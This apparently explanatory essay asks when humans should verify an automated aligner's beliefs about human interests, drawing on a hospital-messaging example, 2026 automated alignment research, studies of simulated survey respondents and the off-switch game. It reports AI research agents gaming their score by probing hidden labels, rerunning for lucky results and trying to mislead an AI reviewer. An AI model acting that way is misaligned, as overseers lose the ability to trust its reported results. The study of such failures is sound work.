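# When and how humans should check what automated alignment systems believe about human interests

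## What is an automated aligner, and which of its beliefs need checking?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. Researchers define this goal differently. In *AI alignment topics*, Paul Christiano defines alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind, is about how to create agents that behave as their user intends. The two definitions are equivalent for most requests, but they differ when someone intends something that is bad for them. Human interests are what is good for people, or what they would endorse on reflection, and either may differ from the preferences people state at the moment.

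AI systems now do part of the work of aligning other AI systems, including rating their answers, applying written principles to particular cases, and designing and testing training methods. An automated aligner is an AI system that trains, rates, corrects or designs training for other AI systems so that they serve human interests. To do this, it has to rely on beliefs about people. Here "belief" means only a claim that the aligner's choices depend on, whether or not it writes the claim down. A wrong belief matters more in an aligner than in an ordinary chatbot because the aligner can build it into another model, which then repeats the mistake in every conversation where the belief applies.

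### From one person's judgement to an automated aligner

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages and explain their test results. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and must train it to answer well. Having a doctor read and correct every answer would be the surest method, but no hospital has enough doctors to do that.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, needs far fewer human judgements. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. During training, the reward model scores the assistant's answers in place of the raters, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early demonstration in which a simulated figure learned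 to do a backflip from about 900 either-or choices made by people. The reward model supplied all the other judgements. A doctor who rates answers for the hospital therefore shapes the assistant mostly through the reward model's statistical guesses about how she would have judged answers she never saw.

An AI rater takes over the comparisons from the doctor as well. It is a language model that receives both answers and written instructions for judging them, then picks one. Developers use AI judges to measure alignment as well as to train for it. In automated auditing, one model steers the model under test into a situation that might lead it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and a separate judge model grades its behavior. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, Claude's developer, describes automated auditing as the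 best overall measure of alignment his field has, though a very imperfect one.

The instructions can become more general. A constitution is a written statement of the principles an AI system is trained to follow; some developers call theirs a model specification. Suppose the hospital's constitution tells the assistant to be honest with patients and considerate of their distress. People wrote that instruction and can defend it, but an AI rater decides what "considerate" requires when a patient receives a scan result at eleven at night and asks what it means.

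An automated aligner takes over most of the remaining work. It decides which situations the assistant should practise, writes the examples, chooses a training method, runs it and reads the results. The people who start it still choose the goal and the measure of success, but they may never see a patient's question.

Suppose the aligner training the hospital's assistant concludes that patients want their full prognosis at once. It could reasonably have inferred this from raters' preference for frank answers over vague ones and from the many complaints about evasive doctors in the text it learned from. It then writes a few thousand training examples in which the assistant, on receiving a result that points to a fatal illness, gives the diagnosis and the survival odds in its first message. The code runs, the reward model's scores go up, and the developer sees nothing wrong, even though the assistant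 will be cruel to patients if the aligner's conclusion is false.

### What the aligner believes, and what a question can do about it

"Patients want their full prognosis at once" contains several claims. One is that most patients would say they want to hear everything if staff asked them. A survey can settle that if it samples patients like those who will open the message, rather than healthy adults imagining an illness. But the average answer is weak evidence about what a particular patient wants, and she might rather wait until her daughter is in the room.

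Another claim is about what is good for patients. A patient may ask for the figures and be worse off that night for knowing them, or may refuse them and later resent the lost months. The patient's own answer is strong evidence of what is good for them. Many would say it should prevail whatever anyone else thinks, but that is a moral position that no survey can establish. There is no laboratory measure of what is good for a patient, and thoughtful people disagree about what would make such a claim true.

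The aligner also relies on a belief about the consequences of an action. It assumes that a patient who reads the survival odds in a first message will understand them, call the clinic and make better decisions about treatment, but she might instead mistake a median survival time for a deadline. Patients have no special authority on what effect the message will have. The hospital could find out by trying two ways of breaking the news and following up, much as it would test a drug. An aligner could be right about the survey result and still do harm because it was wrong about consequences, and asking patients more about their preferences would not reveal the mistake.

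People can check such beliefs through human queries. A human query is a question put to a person so that the answer can teach the system, authorise an action or verify a belief. The same wording can serve any of these purposes, depending on how the answer is used.

A query meant to teach works if it improves the aligner's belief. For example, the developer might ask 500 patients how they would like to receive bad news and add their replies to the training data. A query meant to authorise gets or fails to get permission, and makes someone responsible for the answer. The aligner might ask the head of palliative care whether it may train on her or his frank examples, or the assistant might ask a doctor whether to send a particular message. Approval is weak evidence that the belief behind the request is true, since a busy doctor can approve a message without examining the belief about patients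 that produced it.

Verification tests whether a system already has the right beliefs or values, rather than teaching them. The aligner would first have to make a prediction, for example that eight in ten patients, a week after such a message, will report being glad they were told everything at once. Staff would then ask patients whose answers the aligner has never seen, and compare those answers with the prediction. Answers already used in training are of little use for verification, because the aligner may reproduce them without having learned the reasons behind them. A developer who wants to both train and verify therefore has to pay for some patients' answers that can't be used in training.

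### From ALBA to the automated alignment researcher

The idea that AI systems should help align their successors is about a decade old. Christiano's 2016 ALBA proposal started from a weak agent whose behaviour people could judge for themselves. An amplified version of that agent, given more computation, would oversee the training of a stronger one, and developers would repeat the step. Human judgement would reach the later agents only through the earlier ones.

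In 2022 Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed the more modest target of building a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. *Can we safely automate alignment research* uses his name for such a system, an "alignment MVP", after the software industry's "minimal viable product". His argument relied on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than having it, so people could pick out good proposals from thousands that they would never have thought of. The plan has a serious problem if people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones even with AI help. Leike answered that human researchers' proposals would then have the same problem, since someone has to judge those too.

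In July 2023, OpenAI adopted the plan in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team co-led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and aim to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Leike and Sutskever argued for automating the work because RLHF relies on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. To check the automated researcher, they proposed AI-assisted evaluation, automated searches for bad behaviour, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods would detect them.

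Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he expected to hand over tasks rather than whole jobs, starting with the engineering that alignment shares with the rest of machine learning and moving on to the less well-defined task of deciding which experiments are worth running. For the plan to work, machines would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Filan asked what problem would be left for an aligned system to solve, since any system clever and creative enough to research misalignment is already the dangerous kind. Leike replied that aligning a roughly human-level system on research tasks is a much narrower problem than aligning something vastly smarter on every task. He also said that people should always stay in the loop somehow, even once they can no longer understand everything the systems do.

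The OpenAI team collapsed before its four years ended (Transformer, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, 2026), and Leike took the programme to Anthropic. Two projects published there in 2026 come closest so far to the system he described.

### April 2026: a weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of people overseeing systems smarter than they are. A weak AI model stands in for the people and labels some data, with many errors. A strong model learns from those labels, and Claude's job was to get it to perform as well as it would have with correct ones. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. In the main task, the models judged which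 of two chat replies was better.

The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) ÷ (student taught with correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on test data not used in training. If the teacher gets 60% right and a fully informed student would get 80%, a student that gets 75% after weak teaching has a PGR of 0.75.

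Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. The Claude agents scored 0.97 in five days, over 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which the researchers concede made the test set more like practice material. The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect their quick implementation was the reason, but they also note that the agents' ideas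 tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

The agents gamed the measure in ways that none of the authors had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right and dropped the teacher altogether. On coding, one grouped the solutions by which model had written them.
- Some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
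- Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score move, which let them read off the hidden labels.
- On coding tasks, some simply ran the code to see whether it worked.

Researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. Some methods relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data. Testing on less familiar data, the usual remedy, did not expose these methods because the patterns held there too. People found the cheats and disqualified them.

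Before the agents started, people had also chosen the problem, the models and the measure, built the datasets, removed the giveaway patterns they could find, and put the correct labels on a separate server. They gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse when they had to follow a step-by-step workflow. Afterwards, people read the agents' methods to see how they worked, which took far less time than inventing the methods would have.

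The agents never needed a view about what is good for anyone. On the chat task, the dataset already labelled which reply counted as better, and the agents' job was to recover those labels from a poor copy of them. If the dataset had labelled flattering replies as better, a PGR of 0.97 would have meant that the student had learned almost perfectly to favour flattery.

### August 2026: ten alignment failures

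The second project was closer to an aligner's ordinary work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to an AI monitor for approval. It would then train the model for about half an hour on one processor and receive a score.

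The score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The project took the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks per fault, so a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero overall. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

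| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Model treated | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
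| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently where it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
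| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top methods also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, scores for following explicit instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The project rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but its tests were too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance.

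For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in AI safety research and a paper on one of the faults had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best agent method overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues rightly do not call this a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Perhaps more telling, agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

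Recorded cheating was rarer than in April. Of 1,601 methods, the project flagged 39. In 26 cases the agent had re-run an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, in ten it had imitated the benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer (some did more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three methods for the fault it targeted. An AI monitor searched the logs and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the 39 include only cases that AI checkers caught. According to the project, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

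In this project, people decided which ten behaviours count as failures, chose the models, and picked the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. They also set the rules, which barred agents from copying a stronger model or using test data. Claude models surveyed the literature, approved each method's code, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the conversational audits used as a further test. No person authorised the individual methods. People verified the benchmarks but did not check the agents' own beliefs.

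In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and in about 60 hours brought it to 65% on an audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Much like the hospital's aligner, the agent wrote examples of good conduct for another model, and other AI models judged the outcome.

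### Where the plan stands

Both projects gave the agents a number to improve. Anthropic says that it chose the April problem because a single objective measure made it unusually easy to automate, and that the result does not show that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents the August benchmarks as measures of common failures and says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate because it has a measurable objective, whereas on hard-to-supervise tasks flawed human judgement can miss an automated researcher's errors.

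No such number supports a belief about human interests. In the August project, those beliefs were built into the benchmarks before the agents began. Someone had decided that giving in to a user's opinion is a fault and that a confident guess is worse than admitting ignorance. These beliefs are easy to defend, but they don't cover the hospital case. An assistant that volunteers survival odds to a frightened patient is not being deceptive, sycophantic or biased, and it probably wouldn't lose points on any of the ten sets of benchmarks.

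Leike wrote in January 2026 that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". By then, Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the transcript reading. He also reported that much of a year's effort had brought little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) rejects the view that present alignment is good enough for AI systems to take over from here, citing dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved problems. The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research on its own, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

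Leike is confident partly because he expects researchers to be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since alignment research is their own field. That is reasonable when the automated researcher is working on a training method, but their field doesn't cover what a dying patient should hear, and when. For areas that lack a ready measure, Leike suggests writing a careful rubric and continuing to refine it. Whoever writes a rubric for the hospital's assistant would have to decide whether telling patients everything at once is good for them, which is the belief that needs checking.

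## If an AI can predict what people would say, why ask them?

The hospital could survey patients about how they want to hear bad news. But its aligner has processed more accounts of serious illness than any doctor has read, and it could predict 500 patients' replies in a minute. If those predictions match what patients would have said, the survey seems to add only cost and delay.

Sophie Bridgers and three colleagues at Google DeepMind have argued about this with the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner. They had proposed combining human and AI raters, which they tested on fact-checking, and they expected people to keep a lasting role in confirming that AI systems act on human values. They wrote that values change and that people are "definitionally more accurate" than machines on questions of value.

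Steiner answered that this holds for easy questions but not for hard ones. People answer differently in different settings, and their answers have to be interpreted to reach a good decision. They can even favor a way of deciding that would overrule their own answer. A patient might say that she wants her prognosis at once, but when a nurse asks how such things ought to be decided, she might prefer a method, possibly one run by an AI, that gives the opposite result. If her answers were right by definition, both would have to be right, even though they conflict.

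Bridgers and her colleagues then narrowed their claim. They agreed that people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure, but argued that a human value has to be one that people actually hold, and that an action nobody would endorse even under the best conditions cannot be in line with human values. They concluded that people are the source of information about values, however hard it is to extract, and Steiner accepted this narrower claim.

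This common ground doesn't yet give a reason to ask people, because an AI could in principle predict what they would endorse under the best conditions. Similarly, a patient's blood is the source of information about her blood group, but nobody asks her to confirm the laboratory's result.

Steiner then pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system. An AI that is good at predicting physical systems could work out what the committee would decide and treat that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He also thought this was safer, because holding a real meeting leaves more room for manipulation than building human control into the logic of the AI's decisions.

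Bridgers and her colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Testing what the AI had learned would require some human input. They agreed that people could do less if the AI passed, but would still want repeated checks in case values changed or the system drifted. They also worried that a capable system might behave differently once it was in use.

### Which committee, and who words the question?

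Steiner is right that asking people gives no new information if we already know what they will say. But someone has to choose which committee the AI predicts, how long that committee deliberates and what it reads first. Steiner himself doubts that people can become more accurate, partly because their conclusions change with what they read and how the arguments are framed. Even a perfect prediction of the committee's conclusions would therefore depend on the reading list and the framing.

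An AI could predict what the same people would conclude after each of a hundred different reading lists, as if they had read none of the others, and look for verdicts that hold under most of them. A real committee couldn't do this, because its members would remember the earlier lists. This approach would fit Steiner's preferred strategy of learning a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. Someone would still have to decide which reading lists are fair, and whether a verdict that holds under seventy of them is good enough.

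His point about manipulation is weaker. An AI that revises its proposal until the predicted committee approves is searching for wording that gets a yes, and it can search much faster with simulated people than with real ones. Patients who object to a doctor "keeping things from you" might well agree to "choosing when to hear your results", although the policy could be the same. An aligner that can accurately predict how much a wording changes people's answers can discount those answers accordingly. Whether it does depends on whether its training rewarded accurate beliefs or approval.

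### Checking a predictor against itself

Suppose the aligner predicts that 80% of patients will be glad they heard everything at once. To check, it simulates another 500 patients, and 81% of them are glad. The figures agree because the same model of patients produced both. If the aligner has wrongly learned that patients like frankness, that error affects both the prediction and the check.

Models can pass this kind of check easily. For each model, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same questions to a panel of 30 simulated respondents 20 times. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated answers never differ. The median model scored 0.87, and 23 of 31 models matched or beat the published human figure of 0.78. The models repeated themselves about as reliably as people do, but that isn't evidence that they answered as people would.

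Letting a model grade its own work has a similar problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score simulated debates. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for how well speakers justified their views, while other judges gave them 1.95.

Researchers have already proposed building the predicted committee. In simulation-augmented generation, a model consults simulated members of the public before answering a contentious question. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing a few simulated people, say 10 out of 1,000, who fairly represent the rest. The rule entitles each group to representation in proportion to its size. If 200 of the 1,000 all value some unselected answer at a certain level or higher, at least two of the ten selected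 answers must be worth at least that much to someone in the group.

They prove that the number of simulations needs to grow only logarithmically with the population. But how well the chosen answers represent real people depends on what they call the fidelity gap, the difference between the simulations and the people being simulated. Their experiments tested whether the ten represented the other simulations, but could not measure the fidelity gap because they had no data on how real people valued the answers.

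### How well models predict individuals

Breaking the circle takes answers from real people that the model has not seen. The best-known study of this kind is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then tried to answer survey questions as each of them would. The 2024 version reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives these results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

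| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

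On the measure used in 2024, the best simulation without special training now scores 92%. Always giving the most common answer would score 75%, so the simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and a person's own consistency.

When real money was at stake, Park and colleagues' AI simulations of people predicted their choices no better than guessing the average choice. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour.

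Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and the twins. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, but the same model scored 0.734 without any information about the person. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged 0.20. The twins' average answer was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error from asking ten people, so a developer could estimate what the average patient thinks about as well by asking ten patients.

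Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, while Park and colleagues used a newer model. But Peng and colleagues got no better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the richer interviews and more familiar questions may explain part of the difference. The twins also gave answers that were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. This should worry anyone building an aligner, because an aligner with the same bias would overestimate how much people are willing to leave to systems like itself.

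### Groups, minorities and new questions

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that simulated respondents do best on broad averages, and worse on individuals and subgroups. Even on averages, a lot depends on what the model knows at the start. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 against a system that his own company sells, using European survey questions that were new to that system. He measured the error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the published result:

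TVD = ½ × the sum, over all answer options, of |published share − predicted share|

Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3% of answers and Opus 5 misplaced 3.7%. But the models received the national result for each question, which pollsters had obtained by asking people, and only had to estimate how a particular group differed from it.

Jang and colleagues gave their models no such head start. They had GPT-6-sol play 640 Korean citizens of varied age, sex, education and region, and compared its choices on eight policy questions with two national surveys. Its choices differed from the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. Across all six models tested, the average gap ranged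 from 23 to 31 points, and the simulated groups differed in the right direction in 29 to 51 comparisons. The method may explain some of the contrast with Imam's figures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that chat models can describe a spread of opinion correctly and still fail to reproduce it when they play one respondent at a time.

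Such simulations understate how much people disagree. Two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46% to 47% of the time. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated American's entire demographic identity changed the answers by less than 2% of their error, and race-based attributes had the least effect. Models also underrepresent minorities when working from real opinions. When summarising 1,000 opinions, every model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) represented self-described minority views less well than other views.

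Detailed information about each person helps. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between racial groups. With interviews and surveys combined, it differed by 5.2 points between political groups, but people's own consistency differed by at least as much. But the hospital won't have a two-hour interview with every patient, and a prediction based on averages can easily miss the woman who wants to wait for her daughter.

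It is harder to judge how well a model predicts answers to new questions, because the old ones may be in its training data. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' ratings of 30 known moral scenarios matched people's but failed to reflect small changes of wording that reversed the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two alike. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and current models may well rate the two differently.

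An AI can also reach the same verdict as people while understanding the case differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models broadly reproduced people's moral judgements of whistleblowers but interpreted the disclosures as more prosocial and less hostile than people did. An aligner with this difference could pass a test of its verdicts but misjudge a case that depends on motive.

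### A committee that really met

Jang and colleagues also ran something close to Steiner's thought experiment. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the arguments and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of the arguments for and against, and had them debate in groups of six.

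Initial support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debates it was between 31% and 49%, so all six simulated panels would have halted construction, whereas the real panel recommended finishing. Debate explained little of the shift, since agents that never saw each other's arguments ended within nine points of those that did. Agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched.

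The test was harsh because each agent knew five facts about its person, the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the debates had none of the experts or moderators of the real event. But Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found related weaknesses in 1,980 simulated discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies. Groups of frontier models scored about as well as people on the usual measures of respect and justification. But their views were about a third as diverse as people's at the start, and they moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's moved closer together.

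Steiner could fairly reply that he meant a much better predictor. These results don't rule one out, and Park and colleagues' newer figures show real progress. But for now, a developer who cancelled the meeting would be relying on a prediction that has failed the closest test available.

### Later answers and considered answers

A predictor that passes today can fail later because people change their minds. Doctors once routinely kept cancer diagnoses from patients, and an aligner trained on the opinions of that period would have learned to do the same. Imam's paper includes a small test on surveys conducted after the release of the model underlying his system. The Claude models misplaced 3.7% to 3.9% of answers, compared with 4.1% for a simple method that assumed each group still differed from the national average as it had in the previous survey. But 85% of the test rows came from repeated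 questions. Both methods also started from the new national result, so the test didn't measure whether they could predict a change in opinion across the whole country.

Almost all of these studies test predictions against what people say or choose when a researcher asks. Human interests also include what people would endorse on reflection, and no dataset records that. Park and colleagues' two-week retest shows whether an answer is stable, but people can hold a mistaken view for years. A model could match every survey perfectly and still have learned only people's stated preferences, including errors they would reject if they thought longer. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* warns that success at an easier level of validation cannot justify a claim at a harder one, and considered judgements are harder to validate than anything the paper tests.

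Proposals that depend on simulated reflection, such as Leike's simulated deliberation or coherent extrapolated volition (acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer), need evidence that compares the simulations with what people think after real reflection. Peng and colleagues found their twins better informed and more rational than the humans, so perhaps the twins resemble what those humans would think with more knowledge and time. The reactor panel offers a rough check, because its members did get information and time. Their support for resuming rose slightly after they studied the arguments, but in five of the six models it fell. This is only one panel and one issue.

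### When the answer is also a decision

Suppose a future model predicts every patient's answer perfectly, including the answer they would give after careful thought. Asking patients would then give the hospital no information, but the hospital might still have a duty to ask them.

A person's answer can be evidence of what they value, but it can also have authority, meaning that it partly settles what others may do. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still needs her consent if she is awake to give it, because predicting that she would say yes doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate.

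Medical ethicists have debated whether to predict a patient's choices when she can't be asked. Earp and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a language model that uses information about an incapacitated patient to predict which treatment she would choose. On one view, respecting her autonomy just means choosing the treatment she would have chosen. Critics think it also matters how the prediction is made. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains their worry that earlier predictors relied on correlations with age, race or income, which may have nothing to do with the patient's own values. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports the further objection that even a prediction from her own data differs in kind from a preference she has formed, thought about and authorised.

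The dispute is partly about what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, where the patient makes the decision, from autonomy as authenticity, where the decision fits her preferences. An accurate prediction can serve authenticity but not sovereignty. Predictions may also be wrong for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or background, according to the paper.

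Most of the hospital's patients can speak for themselves, so the hospital can ask for their decisions instead of reconstructing them. What it loses by not asking depends on whether the person has authority over the decision. The 500 people in a survey have no authority over anyone else's care, so if the aligner could predict their replies reliably, the hospital would lose nothing by not asking them. But a patient has authority over when she hears her own prognosis. She may find such questions exhausting and tell the assistant to use its judgement from now on, but someone has to ask her first whether she wants that, because predicting that she would agree would again replace her decision with a prediction.

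## When should an automated aligner stop and ask?

A hospital has to ask a patient about decisions that are hers to make, even when an AI can accurately predict her answer. But most of an aligner's questions are simpler requests for information. An aligner that consulted a doctor about every belief would save the doctor very little work, so it needs a rule for when an answer is worth the interruption.

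### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing straight away. An answer that couldn't change the choice has no value by this measure.

Suppose the aligner is deciding whether to send a patient a message with her full prognosis. The message scores 1 if she is glad to have it and −20 if she isn't. Sending nothing and leaving the news to her doctor scores 0. The aligner can also ask someone who knows what she would want, which subtracts 0.5 for staff time. These scores are invented and rest on the assumption that an unwelcome message does far more harm than a welcome one does good.

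If the aligner is 90% confident that she will be glad, the options are worth:

Sending at once = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

Asking first = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.4

Asking is better because an informant who is always right blocks the message in the one case in ten where it would do harm. At 99% confidence, sending at once is worth 0.79 and asking first is worth 0.49, so the aligner should send without asking. The two are equal at 97.5%, where the expected loss from a mistake (2.5% of 20) equals the loss from asking. Below 50%, the aligner should neither send nor ask, because the informant would probably say no.

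But an aligner rarely decides for one patient. Suppose it trains the belief into an assistant that will send 1,000 such messages, and the belief is either right for all the patients or wrong for all of them. The gains and losses grow a thousandfold, while asking still subtracts 0.5. At 99% confidence, acting without asking is now worth 790 and asking is worth 989.5. Asking remains better until confidence passes 99.9975%. So an aligner should ask about a general belief even at confidence levels where a doctor with one patient could reasonably act without asking.

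### Two errors the calculation doesn't reveal

The aligner estimates its own confidence, and that estimate may be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If the aligner reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it will send the single message based on an estimated average value of 0.79. The actual average will be −1.1, whereas asking would have yielded 0.4.

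The person who answers can also be wrong. Suppose the aligner really is 90% confident, and the doctor it asks judges correctly 80% of the time:

Asking first = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 − 0.5 = −0.18

It would now be better to do nothing. Asking about one patient would be worthwhile only if the doctor were right at least about 86% of the time. Over 1,000 patients, the same unreliable answer would be well worth having, because getting it takes so little effort per message.

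The errors are worse together. If the overconfident aligner asks this doctor anyway and she says no, it should lower its confidence from 99% to about 96%. Sending the message would still be worth 0.18, so the aligner overrules her. Had it started from a well-calibrated 90%, her answer would have lowered its confidence to 69%, and sending the message would have been worth −5.5. An overconfident aligner will ask too seldom and ignore answers that should have stopped it.

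### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it is unsure of U, the value of its planned action to her. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

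A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it doesn't wait, the robot must pick one option for all those possibilities, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Choosing case by case can't do worse than choosing once for all cases, so:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

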